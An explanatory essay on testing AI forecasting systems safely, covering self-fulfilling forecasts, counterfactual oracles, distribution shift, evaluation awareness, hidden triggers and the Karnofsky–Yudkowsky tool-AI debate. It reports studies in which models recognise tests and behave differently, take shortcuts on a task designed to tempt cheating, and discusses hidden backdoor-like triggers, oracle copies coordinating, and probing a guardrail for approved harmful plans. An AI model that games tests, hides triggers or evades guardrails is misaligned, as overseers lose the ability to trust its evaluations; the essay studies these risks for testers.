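The study uses proofs and simulations, with no patient data. It assumes that the model adds one yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. It therefore shows that such harm is possible but does not estimate how common it is. The simulations did, however, produce the harm with treatment effects of ordinary size.

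*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, even fewer of them may survive, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out because it no longer gives them the treatment.

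A silent trial can't detect any of this, because clinicians treat patients as they did before. Accuracy is the wrong measure here, and the best approach is to compare what happens to patients with and without the model.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

A fixed program like chance_of_rise does not choose its forecasts for their effects on readers. A more capable system might learn to do so if its developer rewarded it for the accuracy of published answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design meant to remove the incentive. An oracle, in this context, is an AI system that can only answer questions, and their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

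1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random event decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding the answer an erasure.
2. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. People read the answer only after that.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic grader waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

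The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer to the question about the bank would be 0.1, and an answer of 1 would score badly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 if nobody read the prediction made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on predictions that people read did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the predictions.

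People sometimes want a prediction of what would happen if nobody saw it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future dangers hopes the warnings will prevent those dangers. But an estimate of 0.1 would mislead a bank supervisor who needs to know the risk of a run after publication, because the true risk would then be 0.18.

The design also produces few graded answers. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.02 takes 785 graded questions, so with an erasure rate of 1%, people would have to ask about 78,500. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing real answers by making the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. The answers then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

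Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking an erased question again can bring back the self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose an answer about the bank is erased, and the supervisor asks a second copy of the oracle and publishes its answer, p. The first copy will then be right only if it answers 0.1 + 0.8p. Identical copies give identical answers, so the first copy will be right only if both answer 0.5. The supervisor therefore has to leave an erased question unanswered until the outcome is known, which may be hard if the answer is needed urgently.

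A more speculative worry is that copies of an oracle could cooperate without communicating. Suppose many copies answer the question about the bank, and the supervisor publishes nearly all the answers. If every copy answers 1, the published answers raise the chance of a run to about 0.9, and the few erased answers get an expected Brier score of about 0.10. If every copy answers 0.1, the erased answers score about 0.154. Each copy could work out that the others reason as it does and that they would all do better with an extreme answer. Using one copy per question prevents this if answers to other questions don't affect the same outcome.

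Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers, much as the sandbox for the flu programs accepts only rounded probabilities. This limits hidden messages but doesn't prevent the bank run, since publishing a single number is enough to cause one. They think the worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

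### Cases unlike any in the tests

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a procedure was tested on and the cases it is used on. Suppose a second flu program is identical to chance_of_rise, except that it returns 0.5 whenever admissions have more than doubled in a week. If admissions never rose that fast during the test, the two programs get the same score, however many weeks the test included. The score therefore can't show which program would do better in a winter when admissions did rise that fast.

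A shift can do serious harm while hardly changing the average score. If 2% of real weeks are of a kind that never appeared in the test, a program with a tested Brier score of 0.18 can have an overall score no worse than

0.98 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.196,

assuming that it does as well as before in the other weeks. But the 2% may include the weeks when the hospital most needs a good forecast.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a much stronger argument about AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. Developers need to know how such a system will behave when its mistakes could kill them, but they can train and test it only in conditions where its mistakes aren't deadly. Success in those conditions may not carry over, and if it doesn't, the developers may not get another try.

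An AI system might behave well while people can shut it down and badly once they can't, and developers can't safely test this by giving it a real chance to seize power. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, compares this problem to that of King Lear, who gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him only until they had it. Car makers, by contrast, can crash-test their cars, and drivers can try out a new car on quiet roads.

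The argument can apply to predictors too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that people who know only that a model was trained to predict can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. It also argues that pure prediction is probably the easiest goal to instil reliably, because it is so simple.

One way to address distribution shift is to test a procedure on shifts of different sizes. The tester could build flu programs using only weeks in which admissions changed by less than 20%, then test them on weeks with changes of 20–30%, 30–40% and 40–50%. If the error grows slowly, the programs will probably still be useful for changes slightly above 50%. Withholding cases can also show which kinds of shift a procedure can handle. The weather model described earlier could forecast strong storms in an unfamiliar ocean basin but not storms stronger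 than any in its training data.

Another reply is to extend use gradually, so that each new case differs only slightly from those already graded. A hospital might first use a flu program in ordinary weeks and keep its old method for extreme ones. It could then use the program in more extreme weeks as the program's sealed forecasts for such weeks prove accurate.

Both replies assume that performance gets worse gradually, which is reasonable for most prediction programs. They are much weaker against a system that behaves well only until it could gain by behaving badly, because its record might be perfect until then. Yudkowsky is concerned about this kind of system. Chance_of_rise is not one, since its code shows how it responds to every possible input.

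### Systems that can tell they are in a test

A machine can behave differently under test without being intelligent. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed some of its engines to turn on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. A flu prediction program could do something similar with one line of code that checks the date.

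Large language models can do this without anyone writing such a line, because they can recognise tests from many small clues, an ability called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured it in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) by showing 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the session seemed meant for real use or assessment, and counted how many answers pointed to a test.

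The models' AUC for telling test sessions from real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

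Li and colleagues also found that the judgments depended partly on which model had written the replies in a real conversation. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most realistic. The effect remained after they replaced up to nine of the last messages with new ones, which suggests that replaying recorded conversations doesn't remove every clue. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

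A model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to find out whether it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. In every one, a simple probe of the internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's readings hardly predicted which answers would contain one. In two models with earlier versions available, the internal distinction existed before they were trained to follow instructions.

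Some models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but the rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison uses only one task.

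Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings while writing software. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

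Success depended more on what the models thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly. Even so, testers can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that every model is a little worse than it seems.

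None of these studies measured forecasting, where a sealed live trial can address this problem by giving a procedure exactly the same inputs as in real use. If a random draw decides whether to publish each forecast only after the procedure has produced it, the inputs can't indicate whether anyone will read it. Tests of agents rarely have this advantage, because an agent's actions normally have consequences, which the tester has to simulate. A forecasting model that searches the web could still find an announcement of the trial, so the tester should keep the announcement out of the search results.

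### Triggers that no sample contains

Testing can find a hidden flaw only if some of the test inputs trigger it. If one real input in a million triggers the flaw, then by the rule of three, testers need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of catching it. If the trigger can't occur in the tests, adding more inputs won't help.

The extreme example is the RSA-2048 argument. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, although anyone given them could check them in a fraction of a second. A program could behave perfectly until its input contains the two primes and then do something harmful. A tester can't supply that input, and the chance of finding it by luck is negligible.

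A real trigger would more likely be something the tester can't imitate convincingly, such as detailed news of events that haven't happened yet. Other triggers, such as the passing of a certain date, are easier to find. The tester can run the program with the sandbox's clock set to each day of the next ten years, which takes about 3,650 runs.

People can learn to predict a model's ordinary answers very well without learning anything about how it would respond to a trigger they have never seen. This limits one suggested defence, which is to require developers to prove they understand a model by predicting its answers before they run it.

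The argument proves that sampling can't rule out a hidden trigger, but not that training is likely to produce one. Code that never runs in the tests has no effect on the score, so a search like the one that wrote the flu programs would not tend to create such a trigger. It also would not tend to remove one that appears by accident or that the generator adds deliberately.

How much a tester should worry depends mainly on the kind of procedure:

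- **A short, readable program** can contain a trigger only in its code or its tables. A reviewer would see a comparison with a 617-digit number, and can reject any program with conditions that forecasting doesn't require. This works even if the reviewer distrusts the generator.
- **A neural network that turns a table of counts into a probability** may respond strangely to rare inputs, but it has no plans that a trigger could set in motion.
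- **A large language model that plans and uses tools** is where the argument has most force. It can recognise tests, pursue aims over many steps and respond to a wide range of clues, and nobody can yet read its weights well enough to rule out a trigger.

### Small exposures that would fill the gaps

To learn how publishing a flu forecast changes admissions, a health agency could publish it in only a random fraction of regions. For example, each Monday the agency could pick ten of 100 regions at random, publish the forecasts for only those ten, and compare how often admissions rise there with how often they rise in the other 90.

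If publication lowers the chance of a rise from 0.80 to 0.56, as in the earlier example, the agency needs about 36 published forecasts and 324 sealed ones for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That takes four Mondays. If publication lowers the chance only to 0.75, the trial takes about 65 Mondays, or more than two and a half winters. In practice it would take longer in both cases, because these figures assume that the regions are independent, which they are not, and because people may read a neighbouring region's forecast or remember last week's. Assigning whole groups of neighbouring regions to published or sealed forecasts for a full season would reduce this exposure to other forecasts but require more seasons.

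The same experiment on bank runs would be reckless. Detecting a rise in the probability of a run from 0.10 to 0.18 would take about 290 banks in each group, and a rise of that size would mean that publishing the forecasts caused about 23 extra runs. A regulator could instead show the forecasts to a few supervisors and study how they would use them.

For a medical model, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which a random group of clinicians can see the model's predictions and the rest can't. Researchers compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

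Once a risk score is in wide use, a hospital can still treat a small, randomly chosen group of patients without it, as Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Developers can then update the score using data from patients whose outcomes it hasn't changed. A larger group makes the updated score more accurate, but more patients miss out on any benefit of the current score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give methods for choosing the group's size and demonstrate them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

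To guard against distribution shift, a hospital can start with decisions that are easy to reverse, such as next week's roster on one ward. A simple check can switch to the old method in any week whose inputs fall outside the tested range. The hospital keeps the program's forecasts for those weeks sealed and widens the range only after grading enough of them.

A small exposure cannot prove that a large model has no hidden trigger, but the hospital can limit the damage any one forecast could do. For example, it could let the model change the planned number of free beds by at most 5%. If the plan is to keep 40 beds free, even the worst forecast could then change that number by only two.

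## Judging whether a proposal can be tested safely

Before an AI system exists, people often have to judge whether they could test it safely. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, tried to do this by phone and email in May and June 2011. They were discussing the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worried that a powerful AI might destroy humanity.

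### A program that only reports

Karnofsky suggested that a very powerful AI could look like this:

```
$prediction = prediction_function($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The function takes a fixed body of data and an action someone is considering, and the program prints what would probably happen. Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. A longer version predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes by what the user wants, and reports the best action.

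Tallinn replied that a developer could easily add a short "master" program that carries out whatever the predictor recommends. The developer could also ask the predictor how to improve its own code, which Tallinn thought would be the easiest way to make it more powerful.

Karnofsky doubted that asking an AI for better prediction procedures would work. A program can teach itself chess because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but he thought that learning general intelligence by trial and error would take a perfect simulation of the entire world. Evolution developed the human way of predicting over millions of years in the real world, and a computer would not have that opportunity. Even a much more intelligent system might therefore need massive, slow experiments to improve on it.

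Tallinn expected easy improvements because human intelligence is recent and evolution has had little time to refine it. Evolution also had to build brains from unsuitable materials, and it selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking. Karnofsky accepted some of these points and eventually gave a substantial probability to both outcomes. He considered the question minor compared with his main claim that a predictor could simply report.

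### Trial and error on withheld records

In one email, Karnofsky asked how a program could tell which changes to its code were improvements. For prediction, much of the answer is a proper scoring rule and a set of records the program hasn't seen. A developer can run two versions on the same 1,000 past questions and keep the one with the better score. Hospitals, markets and weather stations have already recorded what happened, so neither version has to act in the world.

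A backtest is a much cleaner test than natural selection because it measures prediction alone. Natural selection could act on a change to a brain only through the life of the animal that had it, so the result also depended on disease, food and luck. At one minute per test, a single computer could run about 13 million backtests in the roughly 25 years of a human generation. Google's software-writing system is evidence that such a search can work, since its flu programs later did well in live forecasts. The system improved the programs but not the language model that wrote them.

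*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints part of a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. In it, Karnofsky distinguished a tool, which calculates the best action and explains it to the user, from an agent, which calculates the best action and carries it out. He expected developers to make tools safe by experiment. For example, people would at first review every request a tool made for more data, and developers would drop a step of the review only once that step clearly worked as intended. Fast grading against withheld records supports his case by making this approach more practical, since developers can discard a bad predictor before anyone relies on it.

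The same records weaken Karnofsky's doubt about self-improvement. If developers can reject a bad predictor in seconds, an automatic search can develop better ones just as quickly. In 2012, Karnofsky suggested ending any self-improvement after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence. A tester can enforce a limit on rounds from outside the program, but a limit on intelligence is less reliable because a test score may understate what the program can do elsewhere.

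Part of his doubt still holds, because he was thinking of a predictor that improves in every domain. There are plenty of records for weather and share prices, but few for wars between nuclear powers. A tester can get some evidence of general improvement by using weather and finance questions to choose changes to the predictor, then testing the changed predictor on questions about epidemics. The search for changes will also start to overfit if it keeps reusing the same questions.

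### Actions that nobody took

Karnofsky's function has to predict the results of hypothetical actions, but records contain only the results of actions that people took. Suppose hospitals tend to open an extra ward when staff expect a surge. Flu admissions rise in 80% of the weeks after a hospital opens the ward and in 40% of other weeks. A program that gives the probability of a rise as 0.8 with the ward open and 0.4 with it closed is perfectly calibrated on these records. If a manager asks about opening the ward in an ordinary week, the program returns 0.8, but the true chance is still 0.4 because opening a ward doesn't cause flu.

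Past randomised trials are a better test, because a random draw decides who gets the treatment. The tester gives the program a description of the trial and the data available before it began, then compares the program's prediction with the published result. A program that treats correlation as cause will tend to do badly. But a language model may have memorised the result, and nobody has run a randomised trial of most new laws or technologies.

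### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that a tool sounds simple only because people describe it in English. Karnofsky's design needed four parts that nobody had explained how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to search for plans and one to explain the chosen plan.

A planner can't check every possible action, because there are far too many. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An unaided human brain can't find such short solutions, so people invented a better method and ran it on computers. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner better than humanity would have to do original research and write its own code, rather than copy the brain's method into faster hardware.

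This example also counts against Karnofsky's doubt about self-improvement, because researchers surpassed the brain's method through mathematics and computing, without millions of years of trial and error. It is also encouraging for testers, because someone who could never find a 20-move solution can check one in a minute by turning the cube.

Other answers are much harder to check. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People couldn't confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted, but a laboratory could make it and examine its shape before any patient received it. Nobody could learn how the protein affects patients over ten years without giving it to them.

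He also warned that a program might choose what to report by its effect on the reader. In a commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it, and the patient commits suicide in response. The report has come true, and the disease is gone at no cost. This objection is serious for a program that developers reward for what happens after people read its reports. It is much weaker for one they select only for accuracy on old records, because influencing readers never improved its score.

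### Karnofsky's later view

Karnofsky later became much more cautious about what tests can establish, and his essay on Cold Takes gives several reasons besides the King Lear problem. One is named after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean while many competitors were caught doping, but was doping too. If developers change an AI system's training and then notice less deception, the system may have become more honest or merely better at hiding its deception. The systems available for study may also lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, much as mice are imperfect substitutes for human patients. Finally, systems far more capable than people might fail in ways that nobody can anticipate.

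The change partly reflects a different view of how AI is built. In 2011, Karnofsky expected people to work out how the brain predicts and then write that method as a program, with separate steps for calculating and acting. The later essay describes neural networks that developers train by trial and error without understanding how they work, so nobody can inspect such a network to confirm that it only calculates.

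The Armstrong problem is less serious when testing forecasts than when testing behaviour. A forecaster can't fake accuracy on sealed forecasts, because the outcomes determine the score. But it could still forecast honestly on thousands of ordinary questions and mislead people on the few that matter most to it.

### Why people overlook safe tests

Unlike a drug, a prediction can be tested without being used, but people tend to assume that testing something means using it. Karnofsky made this assumption in his 2011 emails, where he considered only trial and error in the real world or in a perfect simulation of it.

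People also forget that many outcomes are already on record. Karnofsky imagined a program that took in a dataset larger than any human could process, but he didn't suggest withholding part of the data to grade the program. This is a guess, but people probably overlook recorded outcomes because the word "prediction" makes them think of the future, which nobody can grade yet.

We infer two further mistakes from how the tests work; neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn described them. One is that people may reject every test because each has a gap, without noticing that the gaps differ. Reading a program can't establish its accuracy, a backtest may leak information about the outcomes, and a simulator leaves things out. But a live trial can expose a leaky backtest, and a simulator can include a strain of flu that has never existed. If each of three tests misses 30% of faulty programs, and the misses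 are independent, only 2.7% (0.3³) of faulty programs will pass all three.

People may also demand proof when a ranking would be enough. A hospital manager has to plan beds somehow, so she needs to know whether a program is better than her current method. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that the program is better, switching is sensible as long as a mistake would do about as much harm as a success would do good. When a mistake could be catastrophic, an 80% chance of being right is far too low. Yudkowsky was thinking of systems that could fail catastrophically when he asked designers for exact mathematics and offered to show how the system would go wrong.

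### Why people trust safe tests too much

Several tests can share a blind spot. Suppose again that each of three tests misses 30% of faulty programs, but now 10% of the faulty programs have a flaw that none of the tests can trigger. Even if the other misses are independent, about 11% of the faulty programs will pass all three tests, and adding more tests of the same kind can't reduce this below 10%. Tests could share a blind spot like this if one language model wrote the programs, built the simulator and reviewed the code. The King Lear problem is a blind spot that all safe tests share, because none of them gives an AI system a real chance to take control.

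People may also treat a good score as permission to act. Tallinn's master program needs only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without waiting for human approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix. Some commenters on Karnofsky's critique predicted that people would turn tools into agents because agents are faster and more useful.

Choosing actions by their predicted results also makes the predictions less reliable, for the same reason that the best of 500 flu programs looks better than it is. Suppose a predictor estimates how many hospital admissions each of 500 policies would prevent, when in fact none of them has any effect. If the predictor's errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of ten admissions, the most promising policy will still seem to prevent about 30 admissions. The predictor may have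 passed a fair test on policies chosen in advance, but Karnofsky's longer program searches for the highest prediction, which often has one of the largest errors. Checking the chosen policy with a second predictor built from different data can help.

### Listing the claims

A proposal is rarely testable or untestable as a whole, so it helps to divide it into parts:

1. List the claims that have to be true for the proposal to work and be safe.
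2. For each claim, name the least exposed test that could refute it, and decide in advance which result would do so.
3. Write down what would still be unknown if the claim passed, and what could happen if it were false.

Suppose a hospital wants to postpone routine operations whenever a flu program returns more than 0.8. This plan depends on the program doing nothing except calculating, which a reviewer can check by reading it. It also depends on admissions rising in most of the weeks when the program returns more than 0.8. A backtest could refute that in minutes, and a sealed trial could do so over a winter or more. Finally, the postponements must free beds that flu patients need without harming the patients who wait. Records of past postponements could cast doubt on this, but settling it would probably take a small trial.

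Starting with the lowest-risk tests saves time and reduces risk, because a claim that fails on a laptop doesn't need a live trial. The hospital can then decide what to do next based on what is still unknown. A limited trial is reasonable if a mistake would be small and reversible, but good results on the other claims can't justify risking a mistake that would be catastrophic and permanent.

### A self-improving optimiser from 2012

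In *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (2012), jacobt, a user of the online forum LessWrong, proposed a self-improving AI. Its central part is an optimiser, a program that searches for good answers to problems such as proving theorems or designing hardware. Each sample problem comes with a function that grades answers from 0 to 1, and the optimiser loses a little of its score for every computing step.

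A scorer grades the optimiser by adding up its results on the sample problems, subtracting 0.1 for each unit of length of its compressed code, and dividing by the number of problems. The penalty for length is meant to stop the optimiser from storing the answers. A loop then gives the optimiser a million steps to write a better version of itself. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the step limit doubles and the optimiser tries again.

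The published code contains several mistakes. One sample problem asks for positions in the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9 whose numbers sum to zero. Counting from zero, the post gives the answer as 0, 1, 3 and 4, but those numbers sum to −2, and the correct positions are 0, 1, 2 and 4. The scorer also passes two inputs in the wrong order. The penalty is so heavy that a perfect optimiser with a compressed length of 5,000 would score zero unless it had more than 500 sample problems. The code was only a sketch and all of this is easy to fix, but running it once on a laptop would have exposed the first two mistakes.

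The larger claims can be listed in the same way:

| Claim | Least exposed test that could refute it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer rewards only good answers | Run it on answers already known to be good or bad | Tricks that nobody thought to try |
| Skill on the sample problems carries over to new ones | Withhold some problems, including whole types of problem | Skill on types that nobody collected |
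| The complexity penalty prevents overfitting | Repeat the search with several penalties and compare results on withheld problems | Whether the best penalty stays the best as the optimiser improves |
| The loop keeps improving the optimiser | Run a small version offline for a fixed number of rounds | Whether a larger version would stall or speed up |
| The optimiser never accepts a lower score now to gain something later | Offer a small offline version that exchange and watch what it does | What a more capable version would do |
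| People can use the answers safely | Check proofs by computer and read short programs | The effects of designs too complex to check |

The post suggests using withheld problems to set the penalty. Its main safety argument is that each new version has to improve the score immediately, which jacobt thought would make the system too short-sighted to deceive people or plan an escape. As a precaution, the computer would also be offline while the optimiser ran.

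Commenters objected that evolution also rewards only immediate success, yet it produced people with many aims that don't help them reproduce. Jacobt called this a good point and said that programs with other goals might also be good optimisers. Another commenter asked what would happen if the first optimiser understood the experiment and already had aims of its own. Jacobt advised against starting with such a program.

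That advice is harder to follow now. The 2012 post didn't specify where the first optimiser would come from, and the obvious choice today is a large language model, like those that already edit programs in evolutionary searches. Such a model was probably trained on descriptions of experiments like this one and may recognise that it is in one. The offline test could still refute the safety claim if it showed a model accepting a lower score for a later gain, but a pass would be weak evidence about a more capable model.

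### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a newer system similar to Karnofsky's tool. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to help scientists, check actions that AI agents propose and support safer research on more powerful AI. They also expect it to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution.

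Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed a formal safety argument for the predictor at the centre of the design. The system would work in three stages:

1. Software labels the training material. It records a newspaper report as "this newspaper claimed on this date that admissions rose", but a direct measurement as a fact. The predictor then has to explain why people say things instead of repeating them.
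2. Training brings the predictor's answers closer to the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data. What happens after people use an answer never affects the training, a property the researchers call consequence invariance.
3. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the chance of harm if the system answers and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

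The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. With a threshold of 2, the system would stay silent.

The main theorem states that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue that few possible predictors do this and that training doesn't favour them.

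Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor is dangerous only if it underestimates harm on all of 20 particular questions, and has a 10% chance of doing so on each. The chance of all 20 errors is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if one thing the predictor has learned can cause them all together. Whether the theorem's assumptions hold therefore depends on what training does, which experiments can examine.

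LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the researchers have proposed experiments to test their assumptions. The tests below come from applying the method of listing claims:

| Claim | Least exposed test that could refute it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software can separate claims from facts | Give it documents that experts have labelled, with some false reports planted among them | Errors that the experts also make |
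| The predictor learns what is true, not what people say | Train a small version on an invented world where most sources repeat a falsehood that the measurements contradict | Real questions with no good measurements |
| More computing brings it closer to the correct probabilities | Train several sizes on problems small enough to solve exactly | Whether the trend continues for large models |
| Consequences never affect the training | Read the training code and trace where its data come from | Influences outside the code |
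| Dangerous predictors are rare | Train many small ones from different random starts and look for coordinated errors about harm | Rare failures and larger models |
| The guardrail stops harmful actions | Replay recorded actions with known results, with harmful ones planted among them | Harms unlike any on record |

Consequence invariance could fail even if the training code is perfect. If a company trains five predictors, releases them all and keeps the one that customers like best, the consequences of the predictors' answers have affected the choice. The 2026 paper rules out this kind of selection, but a company's managers determine whether it follows the rule. A tester would therefore have to examine how the company chooses between versions.

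The guardrail also needs a harder test than replaying past actions. If an AI agent can submit 500 different harmful plans, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. A tester can measure this offline by having another program search for plans that the guardrail wrongly approves.

Bengio and colleagues say that their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and that it measures safety against what the data make probable, so the predictor can miss a danger that the data don't reveal. Their paper sets requirements for the software that labels training material but doesn't supply a finished method. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing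 the predictor with partly independent checks. These would help only to the extent that they don't miss the same dangers as the predictor.

### Does useful feedback come only from deployment?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems will become good at most tasks only if people deploy them in the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to raise their test scores without becoming much better at anything else. If he is right, safe tests would be of limited use, and Karnofsky's old doubt about self-improvement would be largely justified.

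Reed mainly argues that the necessary data don't exist. The internet contains plenty of advice about raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because a product's success depends on preferences that people reveal only when they choose whether to buy it. Graders can be wrong too. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. He treats coding as an exception because a program's text is the work itself. He also warns readers that his claims are bombastic.

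Forecasting is a larger exception than he allows for, because sealed forecasts can be checked against new real-world outcomes every week without anyone using them. Grading errors are also less likely, since a forecast of next week's hospital admissions is graded against the actual admissions. A good score on admissions still doesn't guarantee that a program will help a hospital.

The record of AI forecasters doesn't settle the dispute. In about two years, the best bots went from clearly behind professional forecasters to roughly level with them, and their developers could measure that progress without anyone acting on the forecasts. But companies had already deployed the language models inside those bots to millions of people, and some of the improvement may have come from what the companies learned from those users.

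Reed's argument is strongest for actions that nobody has tried. Records can't show how customers would respond to a new product, or how depositors would respond to a published forecast of a bank run. The same evidence is missing when prediction_function has to evaluate a hypothetical action. Getting it requires exposing some people to the action, but often far fewer than full deployment would. A company can offer a product in one town, and a health agency can publish its flu forecasts in 10 of 100 regions.
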